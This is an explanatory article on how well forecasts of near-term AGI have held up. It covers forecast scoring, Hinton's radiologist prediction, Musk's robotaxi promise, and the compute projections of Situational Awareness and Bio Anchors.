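# Forecasts that AI will transform society within a few years, and how they have fared

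## What these forecasts claim and how they can be checked

Since 2024 a number of AI researchers, company heads and forecasting groups have predicted that AI will match or exceed people at most intellectual work within a few years, and that the economy and daily life will change greatly as a result. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the near future, predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger effect over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution. It noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading developers, had all predicted human-level AI within five years. Other forecasters, many of them economists, think that firms and institutions will need decades to absorb such AI. Some AI researchers doubt that present methods will produce it.

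The AI these people are forecasting is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, and the most useful timelines give a probability for each date.

People are already acting on these forecasts, so it matters whether they deserve trust. A government that expects AGI in two years has to prepare at once, while one that expects it in thirty can wait and watch the labour market. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, describes policy exercises held in 2024 where participants' advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how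 much warning they thought they had. (Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and its human authors checked it.) Forecasts also affect their own chances of coming true. A confident prediction of rapid progress draws in money and talent, which may bring that progress about. Moore's Law began as an observation about how fast chips were improving, and the chip industry came to treat it as a schedule.

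### The argument in four steps

Most forecasts of rapid change rest on one chain of reasoning, although their authors lean on different parts of it.

1. The inputs to AI grow by a steady factor each year. Developers use more computing power, find algorithms that get the same result from less of it, and spend more money on both. Sarma and colleagues put the growth in computing power used to train leading models at roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Four years at the lower rate multiply it by 256, and four years at the higher rate by about 1,300.
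2. Capability rises with the inputs. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction error *L* falls as a power of the computing power *C* spent on training: *L* ∝ *C*^(−α), where α is a small positive number. Each doubling of *C* then cuts the error by the same fraction. Forecasters add the assumption that lower error will go on turning into broader ability.
3. Capable AI speeds up AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good described this in 1959: once engineers have a good enough machine, they can set it to designing a better one. The current term is recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human work.
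4. Cheap machine labour changes work and the economy. If software can do a job for less than a wage, competition pushes firms to use it, and the effects reach employment and output.

A forecaster can be right about one of these steps and wrong about the next. Computing power may grow on schedule while AI's abilities lag, since nobody has established how prediction error relates to general intelligence. AI may take over much of AI research without speeding up progress, since, as Sarma and colleagues point out, more automation may be needed just to keep up the present pace. The link between AI's abilities and the economy is perhaps the weakest. Productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after American factories adopted electricity. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but signing up for a service is a much smaller change than reorganising a firm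 around it.

Two forecasters who appear to contradict each other may therefore both be correct. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. The researcher is forecasting when a system with certain abilities will first exist, probably inside the company that built it. The economist is forecasting a measurable change in society, which comes later, after the system has been put into products that people use.

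A forecast that requires several steps is also less likely to come true than any one of them. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four steps an 80% chance, provided the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. That figure is somewhat too low for a forecast that is only about the economy, because cheap machine labour could transform work even if AI never sped up its own development.

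### What makes a forecast checkable

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, includes a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. Anyone with the figures can grade this forecast because it names a quantity, a range and a year. The study also includes a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. This one is hard to grade because it doesn't define such machines, so there is no way to tell whether a program that plays chess brilliantly and does nothing else would count, or one that does well on IQ tests.

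Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A forecast from 1967 put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million, but researchers who later tried to grade it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasts about AI research are even harder to check, because the best evidence on how much AI speeds up the work (internal productivity figures, records of who or what wrote the code) belongs to AI companies, which have reasons to present it favourably.

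In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but ended up auditing the data instead. He argues that a dated forecast needs a defined target, comparable measurements over time, and a rule for deciding when a system has crossed the threshold. Extrapolating from computing power to ability also requires both numbers for the same systems, but only seven of the 62 systems Costa selected had both an estimate of training computing power and a result on the most widely cited measure of how long a task AI can complete. For 19 of the 27 systems whose developers keep the model private, there was no estimate of computing power. The paper is one author's preprint, and its sample does not cover every system.

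Forecasters have a reason to stay vague. Eli Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* team, said in AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to turn out true, but specific ones are more valuable as hypotheses even if any particular one is unlikely. A detailed scenario will therefore almost certainly be wrong somewhere, so it is fairer to grade each claim separately.

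A forecast is open until its deadline passes, however likely or unlikely it looks before then. A prediction for the end of 2027, for example, is still open in 2026 even if it seems hopeless or nearly certain. After the deadline, the forecast is either met or missed by the terms its author stated when making it. A prediction of great change "soon" has no deadline, so nobody can mark it as missed.

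### Reading a probability

Serious forecasters seldom believe that something will happen in one particular year. They spread their belief over many years, and the spread is usually lopsided, because AI can arrive only a little earlier than expected but may arrive very much later, or never. An invented example:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
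| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 11% | 48% |
| 2030 | 8% | 56% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 76% |
| Later or never | 24% | |

The most likely year for AGI to arrive (the mode) is 2027. The year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that it will have arrived (the median) is 2030. Someone with these beliefs can honestly call 2027 the most likely year and also give a 77% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year.

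*AI 2027* takes its name from a modal year, and Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that their medians had been somewhat later. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the *Guardian* and other newspapers had compared the old modal year with newer figures based on medians. The group conceded that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently. The same comparison in the table above would show a three-year delay even though the forecaster had changed nothing.

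The word "predict" is also ambiguous. *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, notes that one person may "predict" the year when human-level AI becomes more likely than not, and another the year when it seems almost certain. In the table, the first year is 2030 and the second, if there is one, is after 2035.

A single outcome doesn't settle whether a probability was a good one. Events that a forecaster gives a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten. Suppose one person gave an event a 30% chance and another gave it 5%. If the event happens, the evidence favours the first person by six to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by only 0.95 to 0.70, or about 1.4 to one. So if a forecaster gave a 30% chance of AGI by some date and it hasn't arrived by then, that is only weak evidence against the forecast.

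With many forecasts, scoring becomes possible. The standard tool is the Brier score: take the gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average the squares. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Say that one forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to an event that does not, while another says 50% to both:

- First forecaster: [(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²] ÷ 2 = (0.04 + 0.09) ÷ 2 = 0.065
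- Second forecaster: [(0.5 − 1)² + (0.5 − 0)²] ÷ 2 = (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.25

Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters can expect the lowest, and therefore best, score by giving the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a score of 0.21 if they say 30%, and 0.30 if they say it won't happen.

A forecaster can earn a good score by answering only easy questions, so Muehlhauser wants a baseline for comparison, such as a simple extrapolation of the previous trend. Forecasts that share an assumption also tend to fail together, so twenty of them may provide only as much evidence as a few independent tests. No forecast of AGI's arrival has been resolved, so graders have to use shorter-range forecasts, such as those that forecasting panels make about scores on particular tests. Skill at these may not carry over to forecasting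 AGI.

Overconfidence can show up before a forecast's deadline. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) discusses 30 questions he had asked his readers about AI in 2027 and 2030. For each, he had asked for a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no outcome could fall within more than half of them. Carlini found similar overconfidence on all the questions, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought AI was a fad.

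### Three traps in judging the record

People remember bold forecasts better than cautious ones. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and found that the founders of AI were optimistic, but that later accounts of their failed promises of thinking machines within a couple of decades contain a good deal of exaggeration. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in several kinds of work. *Life* magazine in 1970 quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article was unreliable, with errors such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

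A lesser-known 1972 survey covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of these, 27% expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. A historian who collects only famous quotations will miss that last group. Selecting examples can bias the record in either direction. In a 2019 study, Muehlhauser complained that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list the prescient examples while sceptics list the failures. Surveys avoid this problem because they record dull answers as well as striking ones, but people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI experts. AI Impacts guessed that this makes median estimates too early by less than a few decades, which could still be a large error in a five-year forecast.

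Even a systematic count can mislead. Sarma and colleagues repeat Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's well-known finding that experts' predictions about AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, had traced that finding to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

AGI also means different things to different people. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. Some forecasters use a much stricter definition, requiring AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Others forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The choice of definition can move a date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date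 was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasting websites need questions that somebody can eventually settle, so they tend to pick narrower targets, which Sarma and colleagues think probably makes their dates earlier.

Loose definitions of AGI let people reinterpret a forecast after the fact. AI abilities are uneven, so a system that beats people in 80% of fields may be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. An enthusiast can then declare AGI under the weakest definition in use, while a sceptic denies it under the strictest. The only fair test is the definition the forecaster gave at the time, and without one the forecast may be impossible to grade.

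The last mistake is to treat a benchmark score as a measure of social effect. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a high score may overstate a system's ability. When researchers removed an answer option from questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, OpenAI's GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test in training. A measure can also change after a forecast is made. Costa compared seven systems on the old and new versions of the task-length measure and found that a doubling on the old scale corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, though seven systems are too few to estimate that ratio precisely. A model that falls short of a forecast threshold on the old scale might pass it on the new one without having changed.

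Even a sound benchmark measures performance only on its own tasks, and jobs include other tasks. In a 2023 field experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, consultants using GPT-4 completed more tasks and did them better than consultants without it when the work was within the model's abilities, but they did substantially worse on tasks outside them. AI's effect on employment and output has to be measured directly, and those figures can lag far behind the technology. Some economists expect productivity to stay flat for years while firms retrain staff and rebuild their procedures, and then to rise. If they are right, neither weak productivity figures in 2026 nor rising test scores are good evidence about whether a forecast for 2035 will prove correct.

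## Earlier five-year forecasts: radiologists and driverless cars

Herbert Simon claimed in 1960, and again in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, that machines would do any human work within twenty years. No such machine existed in 1980 or 1985. The forecast that *Life* attributed to Marvin Minsky in 1970 would have come due by 1978, if he made it at all. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) assembled 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common answer, from experts and non-experts alike, was 15 to 25 years ahead. The paper's comparison of the two groups is unreliable because of the spreadsheet error that Grace found. Its database also appears to count the whole 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists as one prediction, which gives bold public statements much more weight than the survey's cautious answers. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*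 (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases and concluded that experts were generally overconfident.

Two more recent forecasts had deadlines much shorter than 20 years, and each concerned a single kind of work, which makes it possible to check them and see where the reasoning went wrong.

### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference audience that "people should stop training radiologists now". He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. According to the transcript on MRIquestions, he called it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the method used to train large neural networks, would do better than radiologists because it would get far more experience. He added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty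 of radiologists already." The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that the other AI researchers on stage did not object. Gans also separates Hinton's prediction that AI will do better from his advice to stop training people, since one could be right and the other wrong.

AI soon did well on tests. CheXNet, a model released in 2017, could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists, according to Mousa's 2025 *Works in Progress* essay, *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The model was free to use and had been trained on more than 100,000 X-rays. American regulators have since cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology.

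The profession grew anyway. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before. By Mousa's figures, average pay was $520,000, 48% higher than in 2015, though consumer prices rose by more than a third over that decade, so the real gain was much smaller. Vacancy rates were at an all-time high. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists by 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expects the national supply of radiologists to grow by another 26% over 30 years.

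In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, though his 2016 statement did not include that limit. He partly conceded the error, saying he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists together to interpret most medical images, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. As a forecast about radiologists, the 2016 statement missed its five-year date, and hospitals were still short of radiologists when the ten-year hedge ran out in 2026. The narrower claim about images is harder to grade, because "do better" could mean better on a test or better in a working hospital. His advice was bad on either reading, because students who took it in 2016 gave up a career in which employers were struggling to fill posts nine years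 later.

### Why demand for radiologists held up

Models that did well in tests often did worse at other hospitals. Scanners, settings and patients vary between hospitals, and a model can depend on features of the images it trained on. Mousa reports that accuracy fell by up to 20 percentage points when hospitals used models on images from outside the training set. A 20-point drop would take a model from 95% accuracy to 75%, and it would make five times as many mistakes.

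Liability also slowed adoption. When a radiologist misses a tumour, established law determines who pays. If software reads the scan alone, the hospital or the developer may have to pay, and Mousa argues that regulators and insurers have been reluctant to approve or cover such use. Some hospital managers think this is now the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, an opinion piece, disputes Katz's claim and argues that replacement would shift the risk to patients. If Katz is right, Hinton's ten-year forecast was more accurate than it looks from the employment figures. But Katz's claim is about what hospitals could do, and they have not yet tried it on a large scale.

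The main reason may be that reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. By Mousa's account, radiologists spend about 36% of their time on it and most of the rest talking to patients and colleagues, teaching and doing administrative work. Automating image reading therefore wouldn't automate the whole job. If the radiologists in a department work 100 hours, 36 of them reading images, software that halves the reading time saves 18 hours and leaves 82 hours of work.

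Those savings can disappear if cheaper or faster scans lead doctors to order more of them. When hospitals switched from film to digital images, radiologists could work faster, and the number of scans rose. In the invented department, a 22% rise in scans would bring the total back to about 100 hours, assuming the other work grows in proportion. Even if software did all the reading, 64 hours of other work would remain, and a 56% rise in demand would keep everyone employed. Demand may not rise that much, and the calculation shows only that a large gain on one task can leave employment unchanged.

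About half of radiologists in the United States use AI. They use it to decide which scans to look at first, improve image quality and help summarise reports, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

### A million robotaxis in 2020

In April 2019 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, told investors that the company would have more than a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the road in 2020. He expected a software update to turn cars that customers already owned into robotaxis. General Motors had planned to launch a robotaxi service in large cities in 2019, and Ford had planned to have cars without steering wheels or pedals in commercial service in 2021. All three companies missed their dates, and General Motors and Ford later gave up on their robotaxi ventures.

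Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers only in June 2025, in Austin, Texas, with 10 to 12 cars and a human supervisor in each. Musk then promised that the service would be available to half the American population by the end of the year. That forecast failed too. Origo's *Mutatjuk, miért veszélyesek az önvezető autók!* (2026), a Hungarian article on the dangers of self-driving cars, notes that Tesla had not launched self-driving rides outside Austin and that its cars around San Francisco still had human drivers. As of March 2026, an online tracker had counted at most eight Tesla taxis running without a supervisor in Austin, and at least four of those had not appeared for a month, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*.

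The fleet has grown quickly since then. By December 2026 the same tracker, which relies on public data and reports from volunteers, put Tesla's fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, most of them in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions. Kothari cautions in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla has not explained whether its claimed 10 million miles include trips with a supervisor. Three months earlier, the company had claimed just over one million miles without a supervisor (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). The fleet is about 0.13% of the size Musk forecast for 2020. A million robotaxis is now a target in the pay package that shareholders approved for him in 2025.

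Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has expanded much further, city by city. It runs 4,000 vehicles in 15 American cities, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which cites TechCrunch. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles on public roads, and its total had passed 200 million by August 2026.

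Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 50% more than a year earlier, according to state regulator's figures reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The same figures show that empty miles and remote staff still offset some of the savings from not having a driver. From July to September, nearly 48% of the miles had no passenger on board, and remote staff helped the cars about four times for every 100 rides. Alphabet doesn't report Waymo's profits separately, but the division that includes it lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*.

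In China, the largest published figures come from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu. 杨 (2026) reports in *百度Q3财报*, a report on Baidu's third-quarter results, that the service had a presence in 30 cities worldwide and drove 34 million kilometres autonomously in the quarter. The 30 cities include some, such as London, where Apollo Go is only testing, so the number is not comparable with Waymo's 15. The distance is about 21 million miles, less than the 33 million that Waymo drove in California alone. In Shenzhen, orders for fully driverless rides rose by about 170% from the previous quarter.

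### Rare situations and slipping dates

Waymo seems to handle routine driving well, and most driving is routine. The company claims 82% fewer crashes causing injury than an average human driver over 220 million miles, though this is its own analysis and depends on which human drivers and roads it chose for comparison. Unusual situations still cause trouble. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles over the same problem in June, and that the latest incidents came after it had made corrections. Waymo had also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. It still operates on ordinary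 streets in California, but has also suspended freeway trips in other states.

Early figures suggest that Tesla has a weaker safety record. Its cars had nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles, while Origo puts the rate for human drivers at roughly one every 200,000 miles. Nine crashes are too few for a precise comparison, but the cars had human supervisors who could stop them, which should have lowered the rate.

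Permits also cause delays. Waymo, the company with the most experience of driverless service, had planned to open in London in September 2026 but had no permit when the month came. Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* now gives 2027 as the expected date.

Musk's forecast of a million driverless taxis in 2020 was wrong about both the number and the date. Six years later, Tesla's and Waymo's fleets together have about 5,300 vehicles, roughly half of one per cent of that number. But people in several American cities can now order a driverless taxi with a phone, so the failure in 2020 did not prove that such taxis would not work.

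### How far the lessons carry over

Hinton and Musk both reasoned that because AI performed well in ordinary cases, it would replace a whole occupation. Some current forecasts, including those of office job losses, make the same inference, and these two cases give reason to distrust it. A system may perform worse when conditions change, and even if it works, safety and liability rules affect how soon anyone may use it.

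The comparison has limits, however, because CheXNet can only examine chest X-rays and Waymo's software can only drive cars. A hospital that wanted to automate more of radiology had to find a separate tool for each kind of scan or disease, and none of those tools could talk to a patient. The same language model can now draft a report, answer a message, write a program and fill in a form. The variety of tasks that protected radiologists may therefore give less protection to people who do all their work on a computer.

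Mistakes in office work may also be easier to correct in time. A colleague can fix a bad paragraph before it does harm, whereas a car heading into a construction zone has seconds to stop. Software can also reach millions of offices without new vehicles or a permit for each city. These differences suggest that AI could spread through offices faster than robotaxis spread through cities, but a general system can still be unreliable at many of the tasks it attempts, and in law, accounting and medicine a mistake can do as much harm as one on the road. A fall in the cost of office work could also increase demand for it, as happened with scans.

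These two failures show that a missed date can mean quite different things, although two famous cases cannot show how often such forecasts fail. Ten years after Hinton spoke, there is little sign of the fall in demand for radiologists that his advice implied. Robotaxis also missed Musk's date, but Waymo's weekly rides have since grown tenfold in about two years. If a forecast of AGI by 2027 failed as Musk's did, the technology could still arrive in the early 2030s, and a government that had stopped preparing in 2028 would have little time left.

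## Situational Awareness: the 2024 forecast of general AI by 2027

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that used the growth of AI's inputs to estimate when AGI would arrive. Aschenbrenner (2024) called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He expected superintelligence by the end of the decade, and he expected the American government to start a project to build it before then. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure such a project, credits him with bringing the idea into the mainstream. He also has a financial stake in the forecast. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his claims, his investment firm aims to profit before the government steps in.

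Situational Awareness defines AGI as a system that "could fully automate my or my friends' job", where the friends are AI researchers and engineers. Elsewhere it makes a much wider claim, that the systems of 2027 will be able to automate basically every job that people can do remotely. It gives no probability for either claim, but says the most likely year for AGI should fall "later this decade or so", which is weaker than the statement people usually quote.

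### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner counts orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer uses ten times as much computation, which adds one order, and also finds a method that gets the same result from a third as much, which adds about half an order, effective compute rises thirtyfold, or about 1.5 orders.

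He started with the four years between two OpenAI models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023). Public estimates put the training of GPT-2 at about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations and that of GPT-4 at between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. He put the increase at 3,000-fold to 10,000-fold, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. He estimated algorithmic progress from a long-run trend of about half an order of magnitude a year, which researchers had measured first in image recognition and then, less precisely, in language models. That rate would give two orders of magnitude over four years, but he allowed one to two because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2 and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in 2022.

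| Orders of magnitude gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |

Five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading company in 2027 could train an equivalent model in about a minute. But the two central figures in the last column add up to only four orders of magnitude. To reach five, he needs either the larger build-out of computing power or a longer period. His "four years" are nearly five, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

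Aschenbrenner left a third source of progress out of the sum because he couldn't put it on the same scale. This was "unhobbling", his term for removing handicaps that stop a model from using abilities it already has, for example by letting it work through a problem step by step or giving it a web browser. On a set of tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the raw GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time. That rose to 20% after OpenAI's further training, and to nearly 40% with better tools and more training.

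Aschenbrenner expected the largest gain to come from letting models think for longer. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and he put a person's inner monologue at about 100 tokens a minute. By that measure, GPT-4 could think coherently for a few hundred tokens, or a few minutes, while several million tokens would amount to months of work. In an earlier experiment with the board game Hex, a program could make up for a tenfold cut in training by using about sixteen times as much computation during play. If language models behaved similarly, he reasoned, thinking for 10,000 times as long might improve them as much as a thousandfold increase in training. He expected a chatbot that could also use a computer and absorb a company's documents to become a "drop-in remote worker".

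### From effective compute to a researcher's job

The table does not mention research ability, which Aschenbrenner infers from an analogy with schooling. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, so another jump of the same size should produce something like an expert with a doctorate. AI, he wrote, was developing at about three times the speed of a child. He admitted that the comparison was "difficult and flawed", but most of the inference depends on it. He rated both models by impression, and the forecast assumes that the gap between a smart high-school student and a working researcher is no larger than the gap between a preschooler and that student.

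Scaling laws predict only a model's error, so they don't supply the missing step. If the exponent α is, say, 0.05, increasing computation by five orders of magnitude multiplies the error by 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56. An error of 1.00 falls to 0.56, and another five orders of magnitude bring it to 0.32. The formula doesn't predict whether a model with an error of 0.32 can do research.

Aschenbrenner had better evidence in AI models' test results. On MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, the best models' scores rose from about 5% in 2021 to 50% a year later and over 90% by 2024, much faster than professional forecasters had expected. He also argued that AI research is an unusually easy profession to automate. Researchers read papers, think of experiments, run them and interpret the results, all on a computer, and some of the field's biggest advances were small changes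 to the code.

But MATH problems take minutes and have known answers, whereas a research project takes months and nobody knows at the start whether the question is a good one. Aschenbrenner acknowledged this gap. He noted that the internet contains very little text recording how someone reasoned through a month-long project, so models would need a new kind of training to learn it. The step from answering questions to holding a job therefore depends mostly on unhobbling, which includes this training and is the only part of his calculation that he did not quantify.

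AI companies could also have run out of training data. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, while a large public copy of the web held about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed, and repeating the same text soon stops helping. Aschenbrenner saw "a very real chance things stall out" because of this, though he guessed that the companies would find a solution. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, was among the early critics who thought his assumptions needed more scrutiny.

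*Situational Awareness* argues that people should be uncertain about how many orders of magnitude of progress AGI requires, rather than about the year it will arrive. It forecasts about ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s and far slower growth afterwards, because spending on AI can't keep multiplying once it takes up a noticeable share of the economy, and chips will run out of easy improvements. AGI would therefore probably arrive soon if it needs fewer than ten, but might be "a long way out" if it needs a few more.

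### Why Bio Anchors pointed to the 2050s

Four years earlier Ajeya Cotra had done a similar calculation and got a date about a quarter of a century later. Her 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI from several biological comparisons, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and averaged them with weights. She then projected how fast the available effective compute would grow. If AGI needs *R*, developers have *E* today and *E* grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait in years is

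*t* = log(*R* / *E*) ÷ log *g*

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, compared Cotra's inputs with later data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He drew on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who had used measurements by the research group Epoch AI. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. She did not account for training runs getting longer, which raised the total somewhat. Her large error was on algorithms, which she assumed would improve by 30% a year. The measured figure was 200%, meaning that each year a developer needed only a third as much computation for the same result. Together with 3.6-fold annual growth in computing power, that makes effective compute grow about 10.7-fold a year.

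Suppose AGI requires a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, or 12 orders of magnitude. If computing power grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve by 30% a year, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year, or 0.67 orders of magnitude, and AGI takes 18 years. If algorithms instead improve threefold a year, effective compute grows by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year and AGI takes just under 12 years. Correcting the rate of algorithmic improvement therefore moves the date from 2038 to 2032.

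Cotra relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. Alexander attributes the error to the choice of task, since later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra's caution also contributed. Halving every 16 months is an improvement of about 68% a year, but she lowered it to 30% because she doubted that progress on a narrow test would carry over to AGI. That adjustment accounts for nearly a third of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. She wrote at the time that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and by 2022 she had moved her own estimate to 2040.

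Aschenbrenner's growth rates have held up much better. He expected computing power and algorithms to contribute half an order of magnitude a year each, which makes tenfold annual growth, close to Epoch AI's figure of 10.7. He says less than Cotra about the other input, how much computation AGI requires. He only implies an estimate of five orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4, or roughly 10³⁰ operations at GPT-4's efficiency. Nobody can check that figure without building the system. At present rates, each further order of magnitude AGI needs would delay it by about a year, so the same trends are compatible with AGI in 2028 or in the mid-2030s.

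### Computing power, electricity and money

In the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner also projected a schedule for the growth of the largest training cluster, a group of chips working together to train one model. He measured cluster size in units of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time.

| Year (approximate) | Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
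| 2024 | 100,000 | 0.1 GW | billions of dollars |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | tens of billions |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | over $1 trillion |

The first row nearly matched what already existed, since Musk's company xAI switched on a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis that July. A year later the industry was behind schedule. The forecast implied about 300,000 H100s by mid-2025, but the largest training runs outsiders could verify used 100,000 to 150,000. The industry then caught up. By one estimate, the largest sites of 2026 hold about 400,000 newer chips, which have the computing power of roughly a million H100s and draw about 0.9 GW. A large site may also serve customers or run several jobs at once, so this doesn't show that anyone has trained a single model on the equivalent of a million H100s.

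Tenfold growth every two years means doubling about every seven months. *Largest AI Data Center* reports exactly that pace for the computing capacity of the largest site. Power has grown more slowly because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, 0.9 GW in 2026 becomes a little under 5 GW in 2028, half of what Aschenbrenner projected. An older trend in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* implies that the leading machine in June 2030 will cost $200 billion and need 9 GW, compared with his projection of $1 trillion and 100 GW. It is too early to check his projections for 2028 and 2030, but the power figures look too high.

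The computation used to train individual models is harder to judge, because companies rarely disclose it. Estimates from June 2025 put xAI's Grok 3 at about twice his trend line and recent OpenAI and Anthropic models at a third to a half of it. Estimates of algorithmic progress, based on published techniques, ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. His figure of 0.5 falls in the middle, but the range is so wide that this is weak evidence for it.

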